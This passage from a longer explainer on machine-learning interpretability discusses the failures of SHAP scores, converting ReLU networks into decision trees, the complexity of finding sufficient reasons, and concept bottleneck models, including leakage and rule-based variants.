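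Even that promise depends on how the averages handle related features. Suppose the museum considered only age, but every child was a member and no adult was. If the averages treat age and membership as independent, membership scores 0. If they are taken over the visitors who actually come, membership reveals age, so each feature scores 1/4 and membership gets half the credit for a decision that never uses it.

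The reply about average effects works for the museum, where the relevant feature at least has the larger score. It is less convincing for an example by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. Their model contains an adjustable number, and setting it to 1 gives these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
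| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. But $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0 and $x_2$ has a score of 1. The average output is 0 when neither value is known, and learning $x_1$ first raises it to 1. Learning $x_2$ first raises it to 2, and then learning $x_1$ lowers it to 1. The score of 0 for $x_1$ is the correct average of these changes of +1 and −1, but someone who used the scores to decide which feature to investigate would choose the wrong one.

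Létoffé and colleagues wrote the paper partly to answer two possible objections to the earlier examples, that such cases might be rare and that they treated class labels as numbers. They prove that arbitrarily many yes/no classifiers have misleading scores, and that the problem also affects models with numerical outputs, including very smooth ones. These proofs don't show how often the problem affects models used in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions, but left the distribution of such functions to future research.

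### Changing what the scores average

Three of these critics, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), argue in *The Explanation Game* that the method is worth keeping in a revised form and that its failures come only from the choice of $v(S)$. They replace the average output with a value that is 1 if the features in $S$ are a sufficient reason and 0 if they aren't. This resembles a vote, in which a group either has enough votes to win or doesn't. The rest of the formula stays the same.

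For the child without a membership, $v(S)$ is now 1 whenever $S$ includes age and 0 otherwise, so age scores 1 and membership scores 0. In the example by Létoffé and colleagues, the scores also swap, to 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For a child with a membership, each feature scores 1/2.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) considers several revisions and finds that some still have the old problems. One version averages how often the decision stays the same. For the child without a membership, the decision stays the same exactly when entry is free, so this version gives −1/8 and 3/8 again.

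The revised scores also can't show that lacking a membership usually counts against visitors, so a museum that wanted to know this would still need the original averages. They can be slow to compute, too. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even for very simple classifiers, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Any score that always correctly reflects relevance has the same difficulty. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a practical way to estimate their scores with guarantees, but the experiments behind it are preliminary.

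*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says that much of the research on scoring features relies on Shapley values, and lists misleading scores among their known limitations.

### Why not use the tree itself?

Researchers found these failures in models small enough to write out in full. Marques-Silva and Huang started from a decision tree with four yes/no features, so they could check all 16 inputs, find every minimal reason and compare the SHAP scores with a correct answer. If the museum's rule had been hidden in an opaque model, nobody could have told from the score of −1/8 that membership was irrelevant to this child. Traceable models are therefore useful for testing post-hoc methods, although a method that works on a small tree may still fail on a large network.

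For real decisions, someone who has an accurate tree has little need for a separate method to estimate the tree's reasons. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should design interpretable models from the start in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. One of her reasons is that a post-hoc explanation can't agree with the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model.

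*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A secret tree with only two tests would therefore count as a black box. The paper's example is an outside company's proprietary air-quality model, which Google used instead of the US Environmental Protection Agency's index during California's 2018 wildfires.

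The main objection is about accuracy. Lundberg and Lee wrote that on large modern datasets, the most accurate models are often too complex even for experts to interpret. If a hospital's opaque model detects more cases of a disease than its best tree, using the tree means missing more diagnoses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* replies that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most people don't even try to build an interpretable model. The disagreement is therefore partly about who has the burden of proof. Rudin wants people to look for an equally accurate interpretable model before they accept a less transparent one.

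Rudin's case is strongest when the features already mean something, as they do in medical or financial records, and weakest for images and text. In Izza and colleagues' results, the IAI trees for census income and bank marketing were more accurate than ITI trees with many times as many paths. For spam and letters, the larger trees were clearly better, but even a tree with 2,429 paths recognised only 68 per cent of letters. These comparisons are all between trees, so they show only that greater size doesn't always help. Michie's chess experiment supports Rudin more directly, because better features made similar trees far more accurate. Against Rudin, Blazek and Lin's network without convolution made many more errors on handwritten digits than an ordinary network of the same size.

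Even interpretable models can have redundant paths. Rudin helped to develop optimal sparse decision trees, which are learned by algorithms that search for small, accurate trees. Izza and colleagues examined four published examples and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of their paths were redundant. One path tests five features when two would be enough. A physician who reads such a path might consider symptoms that made no difference to the prediction.

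In the 2020 experiments, removing the unnecessary tests took an average of only 0.06 seconds for a whole IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree. The shortened reason is a post-hoc explanation, since a separate program computes it after training, but it is exact because the program works from the tree's own structure. The same search can take far more computation in a neural network.

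## Rewriting a trained neural network as a tree of comparisons

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite many neural networks as decision trees that give exactly the same output for every input. Aytekin argues that these networks are therefore already interpretable, and that it is obsolete to regard neural networks as black boxes.

The result applies to units with a piecewise-linear function, meaning one whose graph consists of straight pieces. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces any other total with zero:

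$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU unit is active if its weighted sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Testing whether the sum is positive is one of the two usual forms of primitive test, and every path through Aytekin's tree contains one such test for each unit. Each path ends in a formula for the network's output.

### A network with two units

Suppose a network has two inputs and computes

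$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

For the input (5, 3), the first unit's total is 5 − 3 = 2, so it outputs 2. The second unit's total is 3 − 5 = −2, so it outputs 0, and the network's output is 2. The trace is "x1 − x2 is positive and x2 − x1 is not, so the output is x1 − x2, which is 2".

Two tests with two possible answers each give four branches:

| Is x1 − x2 positive? | Is x2 − x1 positive? | Output | Inputs that reach this branch |
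|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | None, because each input would have to be larger than the other |
| Yes | No | x1 − x2 | x1 is larger |
| No | Yes | x2 − x1 | x2 is larger |
| No | No | 0 | The inputs are equal |

We can delete the impossible branch. We can also delete the branch for equal inputs, because x2 − x1 is also 0 when the inputs are equal. The only remaining test is whether x1 is larger than x2. If it is, the output is x1 − x2, and otherwise it is x2 − x1. The network therefore computes the absolute difference between the inputs.

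The trace for (5, 3) is exact, but someone could follow it without realising that (3, 5) gives the same output. Writing out all four branches doesn't make this obvious either. It becomes clear when we simplify by removing the cases that can't happen and notice that the two remaining formulas are the same rule with the inputs swapped.

Aytekin simplified the tree of a small network trained to compute y = x². The tree had 16 leaves, and removing the impossible and redundant ones left five. Each leaf has a straight-line formula, so the network approximates the curve with five straight pieces. The description "the network squares its input" is therefore only roughly true, and the error grows without limit as inputs become very large.

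### Adding another layer

Suppose we add a unit that computes relu(y − 1). This unit adds a different test to each branch. If x1 is larger, y is x1 − x2, so the unit tests whether x1 − x2 − 1 is positive. If x2 is larger, it tests whether x2 − x1 − 1 is positive.

In general, the totals in the second layer are

$$\mathbf{W}_2 \mathbf{D}\,(\mathbf{W}_1 \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ contain the weights of the two layers, and $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ their constants. The matrix $\mathbf{D}$ keeps the totals of the first layer's active units and sets the others to zero. Once the first layer's tests have determined $\mathbf{D}$, the whole expression is a weighted sum of the original inputs. Further layers work the same way.

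Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove the equivalence for networks in which information only moves forward. They describe the tests as a hierarchy of concepts, in which the first layer divides up the inputs and later layers refine the division. But the tree can split up a concept. The added unit checks whether the inputs differ by more than 1, and in the tree this check becomes two tests on different branches.

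The conversion has one practical use in explaining a decision, which is calculating exact SHAP scores. Within a branch the network is a single weighted sum, so Villani and McBurney can calculate a feature's score as its weight times the difference between its value and a baseline value. For the input (5, 3) and the baseline (4, 1), the scores are 1 and −2. This only works if every mixture of the input's and the baseline's values stays on the same branch. It fails for the baseline (2, 4), because the mixture (2, 3) is on the other branch. Marques-Silva and Huang's objection to SHAP still applies, because it concerned exact scores.

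Researchers had converted networks into trees before Aytekin. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, 2022) describes several methods, including the Exact Convertible Decision Tree. Many older methods produced trees that test one feature at a time. These trees can need an intractably large number of rules because a network's boundaries are usually slanted, which is the staircase problem from the door example. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the opposite conversion. The regions of a tree that tests one feature at a time are made of boxes, and approximating them accurately with a shallow network can conflict with keeping the network's boundary simple.

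### How many branches there are

A network with $n$ ReLU units becomes a tree with up to $2^n$ branches. Aytekin acknowledges that even 64 units could give $2^{64}$, about 18 quintillion, which he calls "already intractable". However, many of those branches may be impossible, and for a single layer, a formula gives the largest number that can remain.

With two inputs, the boundary of each unit's test is a straight line on a chart, and the lines divide the chart into regions. The first line makes two regions. A new line can cross each earlier line only once, so the nine earlier lines cut the tenth into at most ten pieces, and each piece splits a region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 56 regions, although ten yes/no tests have 1,024 combinations of answers.

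For $n$ units in one layer and $d$ inputs, the maximum is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) credits this limit to Zaslavsky (1975). With ten units and two inputs, the limit is again 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. It is much less helpful for images. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals $2^n$, so the tree for 64 units connected to a 784-pixel digit could still have all 18 quintillion branches.

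Extra layers can multiply the number of regions. Three units with two inputs make at most seven regions. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a second layer of three units can divide each of these into seven, for a maximum of 49. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

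Real networks may have far fewer combinations of active and inactive units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that with random starting weights, the average number of combinations is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In the paper's experiments, this also held during training. For 100 units and two inputs, the bound is about 10,000, compared with $2^{100}$ possible combinations. But for 784 inputs, the bound is larger than $2^{100}$, so it doesn't help.

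Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "region" in use that can give different counts. In the two-unit network, the branch for equal inputs is only a line on the chart, so some definitions count it as a region and others don't. One of their examples, a network with six hidden units, has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

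The trace of a single decision is much shorter than the tree. In the 64-unit network, an input goes through 64 tests, one per unit. But each test can involve every pixel, so the trace for a 784-pixel image can contain 50,176 weights. The tests use the same weighted sums that the network calculates when it runs. Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* uses $M$ units to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves without writing the tree out. Converting the network to a tree adds no information and can make the model vastly larger.

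### The difficulty of finding short reasons

One way to shorten a trace is to look for a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard this and similar problems are for different models with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known algorithm is fast in every case.

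| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some values fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

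Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, including that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, the network is harder to explain than the tree on all four questions. Whether a tree or a single weighted sum is easier to explain depends on the question. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a weighted sum's decision, Barceló and colleagues rank the values by how strongly they favour the decision, then take values from the top of the list until they have enough to guarantee it.

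Izza and colleagues' fast algorithm finds a minimal reason, from which nothing can be dropped, but this may not be the smallest one. The algorithm is therefore consistent with the NP-complete entry for trees, which is about finding the smallest reason. Suppose a museum gives free entry to members and to local children. A local child who is also a member has two minimal reasons for free entry, "a member" and "local and under 18". An algorithm that tries dropping the membership first ends up with the longer one.

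Sufficient reasons are easier to check in trees than in ReLU networks, even though every ReLU network is equivalent to a tree. To check one in a tree, a program looks for a path that agrees with the fixed values but ends in a different verdict. This is fast relative to the size of the tree, but a network's tree can be exponentially larger than the network. The trees that Barceló and colleagues analyse also test one feature at a time, so the fast methods for them don't automatically work on Aytekin's weighted-sum tests.

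Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. Under a common assumption in complexity theory and a limit on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a quick answer for a particular network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers define in terms of people.

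*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding a smallest reason for a network is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the inputs are continuous, and even when the reason only has to hold for inputs close to the one being explained.

Another approach accepts a reason that preserves the decision with, say, 70 per cent probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes an earlier result that finding even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees. One cause is that adding a value to a reason can lower the probability. In the original museum example, with free entry for anyone who is a member or under 18, 75 per cent of all visitors got in free, but only 50 per cent of non-members did. For a child without a membership, an empty reason, with no values, would therefore reach 70 per cent,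 but "not a member" would not. An algorithm that tries dropping each value once, starting with age, keeps the age because dropping it leaves 50 per cent. It then drops the membership value and stops, even though the age is now unnecessary too.

Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all inputs to find which features are usually enough to determine the decision. For the original museum, if we know nothing about two visitors, the chance they get the same decision is 62.5 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent if they have the same membership status, and to 100 per cent if they also match on age. Matching on more features never lowers this average, so a program can safely drop features one at a time.

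They prove that this makes minimal global reasons fast to find for decision trees, and even for neural networks if the average is over a fixed dataset. This is an improvement, but a global reason identifies the features that matter in general and doesn't explain why one child got in free. A guarantee over a fixed dataset also doesn't cover inputs missing from it, like the garage door that fooled the imitating tree.

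Simplifying the tree is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. If there is only one, the entire tree reduces to a single formula, the best possible simplification, but no known method can reliably detect this case quickly.

### Smooth units and attention

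The conversion is exact only when each unit's activation function consists of a finite number of straight pieces. Aytekin notes that a smooth activation function would need an infinitely wide tree. Blazek and Lin's essence neural networks use a smooth function. A finite tree can only approximate such a network, which again raises the question of where the tree and the network disagree.

Most language models also use attention, which scores pieces of text called tokens and turns the scores into weights with a smooth function called softmax. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and any small change in a score changes both weights. Su and Liu explain that the usual methods of counting regions therefore don't apply directly. The scores are also difficult to handle because attention calculates them by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Villani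 and McBurney show that multiplying the outputs of two layers produces higher-order formulas instead of weighted sums.

Su and Liu do find regions in the limit where the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. Their analysis holds fixed the tokens' keys, the quantities that attention compares with its query. For $N$ tokens, $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads working in parallel and $d$ numbers representing each token, the maximum number of regions grows as

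$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)L}$$

For a single layer with 12 heads, 1,000 tokens and $d = 768$, this expression is already $10^{36}$. Su and Liu also prove that ordinary softmax gives the most weight to the same token as the limiting version does. Testing whether one token scores higher than another is therefore still valid in a real model, but a trace made only of such comparisons would omit how much the other tokens contributed.

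### What an exact trace doesn't provide

Explainability by construction requires more than an exact trace that can be read from the weights, since every ReLU network has one. Aytekin's conversion gives a faithful trace, but no one can use a trace of 50,176 pixel weights as an explanation. Villani and McBurney come close to treating an exact trace as enough when they write that a tree allows us to "fully comprehend" a network's overall behaviour, although they admit that finding and storing all its regions is a challenge.

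An explanation also needs a description of the concept that covers many branches, such as "the difference between the inputs". The inputs have to mean something, and the words have to match the formula. If x1 and x2 are two people's heights, "how much taller the first person is" would be wrong, because the output is the same when the second person is taller. Finally, someone has to test whether people can use the description. For example, a person who understands it should be able to answer 2 for the input (3, 5) without going through the branches.

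## Image classifiers that predict through named concepts

Converting a network into a tree gives exact tests for its concepts but no words for them. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training. For a bird classifier, they might list "yellow legs" and "black wings", then label the training images with these concepts. The network learns to predict the concepts, and a second, usually simpler model identifies the bird from those predictions alone. Researchers had tried this by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to modern networks and closed most of the accuracy gap.

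The model consists of two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The encoder $g$ turns an image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the predictor $f$ turns the scores into an answer $\hat{y}$. Since $f$ doesn't receive the image, its answer depends on the image only through the scores.

### Correcting the colour of a gull's legs

Suppose a model has to distinguish ring-billed gulls from herring gulls. Adults of both species have grey backs, but the ring-billed gull has yellow legs and a black band around its bill, while the herring gull has pink legs and no band. For a photograph of a ring-billed gull standing in shadow, the encoder outputs 0.1 for "yellow legs", 0.7 for "black band" and 0.9 for "grey back".

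Suppose the predictor has learned to answer "ring-billed gull" if

$$4 \times \text{yellow legs} + 2 \times \text{black band} > 3$$

and "herring gull" otherwise. The grey back has a weight of zero because it doesn't distinguish the two species. The total is 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8, so the model wrongly answers "herring gull".

A birdwatcher who looks at the scores can see that the one for yellow legs is wrong, even if she doesn't recognise the species. When she changes it to 1, the total rises to 5.4 and the answer becomes "ring-billed gull".

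Koh and colleagues tested such models on two tasks. One was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 yes/no concepts. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They trained the two functions in three ways:

- Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept labels and $g$ separately.
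- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, balancing errors in the concepts against errors in the final answer.

| Model | Arthritis grade, root mean square error | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
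| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also trained probes to find the bird concepts in an ordinary network that had already been trained. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong. Training the network with the concepts made them much easier to recover.

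To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This doesn't show how much a radiologist would help in practice, because a radiologist could make mistakes. The simulation treated the dataset's values as correct, although most of them came from a single radiologist.

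The step from concepts to answer is readable only if $f$ is simple. For the birds, $f$ was one weighted sum per species. For the X-rays, $f$ was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could change a concept and see the effect but couldn't read the rule. When Koh and colleagues replaced this network with a weighted sum, the accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, which they couldn't explain.

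### What "yellow legs" responds to

The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so a prediction can be traced back only to the concept scores. The model's design does not show which pixels raised or lowered the score for yellow legs, or whether those pixels belonged to the legs.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps to look for the pixels relevant to each concept. These post-hoc images highlight the parts of a picture to which an output is most sensitive. The maps for "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg, and those for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. The researchers acknowledge that saliency maps may be poorly suited to these models. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that models could predict a concept about a part of the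 bird, such as the length of its bill, when that part wasn't visible.

Koh and colleagues gave all birds of one species the same concept labels, by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network could therefore reach perfect concept accuracy on ordinary crows by recognising a crow's head and outputting "black wings", but it would give the same output for a white crow.

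Another experiment suggests that concepts do make the network less dependent on irrelevant parts of the image. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2 per cent. Each concept had appeared with many species, and so on many backgrounds, which made the background a less useful clue to the concept. Even so, the bottleneck model made more than twice as many errors as on the original photographs.

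### When the concept is harder than the class

Explaining "ring-billed gull" by "yellow legs" suggests that the network recognises the legs first. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) checked whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with a feature above images without it, adjusted so that scores for rare and common features are comparable.

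For the bird dataset, the median score was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. For a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, it was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. One post-hoc method explained "bathroom" (43.3 per cent) by five concepts that were all harder to learn: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

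The comparison favours the classes because their scores came from networks trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a weighted sum of features from a general-purpose network. Koh and colleagues trained their whole encoder on the concepts and did far better. But if the species really is easier to recognise than its legs, a network trained to predict both may infer the legs from the species, while the explanation says it inferred the species from the legs.

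### Leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show how concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are named after. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Half the remaining digits were odd, so a predictor that used only these concepts should have been right 50 per cent of the time.

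The predictor was right 69 per cent of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the encoder first, without labels for which digits were odd, so training did not reward it for encoding that information. The information leaked through the scores, which vary with an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, a 9 might score 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 0 might score 0.001. Both scores mean "no", but the predictor can learn that slightly higher scores tend to belong to odd digits. The explanation "this digit is odd because of its score for 'is a 4'" would then be faithful to the predictor, but a reader could not learn from the concept's name why the score mattered.

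*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for it, and $Y$ is the correct answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the digit experiment, the right-hand side is zero because the true concept values never vary.

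Joint training makes leakage worse because it rewards the encoder for passing on any information that improves the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on the knee X-rays with one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of the eighth concept had an error of 0.78. The joint model's error with that one concept was 0.45, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten. A score meant to measure one clinical sign therefore contained nearly all the information the model used to grade the knee.

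With independent training, the error for the same concept was 0.79, about the lowest possible using its true value. The predictor had been trained only on true labels, so it had not learned to use the extra information. Leakage may also partly explain why joint training gave fewer errors on the birds.

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together encode a surprising amount of information about an image. Twenty of them, for example, have over a million possible combinations of answers.

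A model can also have a low leakage score when its concepts don't explain its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and ECBM, another of the designs, scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so there was little reason for extra information about the answer to leak into them.

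### How many concepts people can use

Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can cope with, using 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and ticked the concepts they could see in it. Their choices determined a score for each of four possible classes, and they then guessed which class the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

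| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the class that scored highest on the ticked concepts matched the model's answer. People missed more concepts as the list grew, but this hardly affected the match rate. The concepts also gave little advantage over example images, which took less time.

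Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a separate question about preferences, in which 82 per cent of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent chose 64. The limit is a reasonable guide to how many concepts people will tolerate, but the study didn't test whether they perform worse with 64.

### Taking the concepts from the trained network

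People may choose concepts that the network can't learn or that don't help with the task. Language models also generate such concepts, for example "warm to the touch" for images of skin lesions. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead start from an ordinary trained network and look for concepts it already uses.

Their method has four steps:

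1. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, re-expresses the first network's activations through a new set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image.
2. For each unit, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept according to whether the named concept is present.
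4. A new encoder learns the concepts from these labels, and a weighted sum with few non-zero weights predicts the class.

De Santis and colleagues train a new encoder instead of using the autoencoder's units directly, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a unit does. The same problem arises when naming units in networks without a bottleneck. The new encoder at least learns from images that GPT-4.1 judged to fit the name.

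To keep explanations short, they count how many concepts it takes to cover 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class's score, and set the average at five. Some predictions need more than five, and the remaining concepts can still contribute up to 5 per cent, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a restriction to five concepts for each prediction.

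| Images | Concepts in total | Ordinary network | De Santis and colleagues | Best other concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 everyday categories | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The figures are accuracies, and all the concept models have the same average of five. The new method is 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network but clearly more accurate than the other concept models.

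A person could use the explanation to correct a mistake. In one case, the model classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which weren't in the image. Setting that score to zero changed the answer to the correct class.

De Santis and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing the names of the bird concepts with random words and redoing the labelling with those words. With an average of five concepts, the real names gave better accuracy. With ten or more, random words did about as well. Even with few concepts, random words gave much higher accuracy than chance.

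The researchers acknowledge that concept prediction "remains a black-box", as in Koh and colleagues' models. Some of the concept names also look doubtful. Those for ordinary moles include several skin tones, probably because GPT-4.1 received images with the skin around the mole highlighted and gave too much weight to the colour.

### Matching regions to training images

COMiX (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) explains its answers with pictures instead of words. It might classify a photograph as a dog because one region resembles a region of a training image of a dog.

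COMiX uses a B-cos network. For any one image, the network's whole computation reduces to a single set of weights, as it does on one branch of Aytekin's tree. A B-cos unit gives a high output only if its weights line up with its input, so the weights for a strongly active feature tend to resemble part of the image. COMiX can display these weights as a highlighted region.

To classify an image, COMiX first finds the training image with the most similar features overall and takes its label as a provisional class. It then selects the few features most informative about that class. For each selected feature, it finds the training images with the closest values and counts their labels. It predicts the label with the highest count across all the selected features.

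The explanation shows the training images used in the vote, so it is more faithful than a separate search for similar images would be. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe the method's efficiency as competitive with that of other inherently interpretable designs. On ImageNet, COMiX scored 48.82 per cent higher than the best earlier method on C-insertion, one of their measures of how faithful the explanations are. C-insertion does not measure classification accuracy.

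COMiX doesn't trace why two regions count as similar. It compares one number from each image, and two regions can produce the same number without looking alike to a person. Even if they do look alike, the reader still has to guess whether the colour, the shape or the texture mattered. The provisional class also affects the decision, because it determines which features are used, but it depends on all the features at once. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that identical explanations lead to identical answers when every vote agrees with the provisional class. The proof therefore doesn't cover close decisions, when an explanation is often most useful.

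### Choosing from a list of rules

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with logical rules. Its model learns a small set of rules. Each rule requires some concepts to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. For example, a rule for "apple" might be "red and not square", which ignores whether there is a table. For each image, one neural network predicts the concepts and another selects a rule. The model then applies the rule exactly as written.

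People can read the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model. They can also edit it and use it to prove things about the model's behaviour. For example, if every rule for "apple" includes "not blue", the model will never answer "apple" when it has detected the concept "blue", whichever rule the network selects. It may still answer "apple" for a blue object that the encoder fails to recognise as blue.

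The weak point is the network that selects the rule, because it receives the whole image. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough to make the concepts irrelevant: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". If the selector classifies the image as "apple", it can select the first rule, and if it classifies the image as "not an apple", it can select whichever of the other two gives "no" for that image. The model would still apply the rule correctly, but the selector would have already determined the answer.

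The same proof shows that the model can in theory be as accurate as any neural network, whatever its concepts are. Debot and colleagues report that in their experiments it achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and interpretability than existing concept models, and that it learned rules matching the known correct ones. To discourage empty rules such as "always yes", they train the model to prefer rules that resemble the typical concepts of the images they apply to, such as "red and not square" for many apples. This helps only with positive answers, because a rule that leads to "not an apple" doesn't have to resemble the image. The method also doesn't trace why the selector chose one rule over another.

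### Concepts in a language model

The company Guide Labs has extended the approach to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with concepts built into its structure. Guide Labs says that every token the model generates can be traced to the earlier text, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. It also says that it trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and that the model's performance is "within range" of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, a phrase that doesn't specify how large the gap is.

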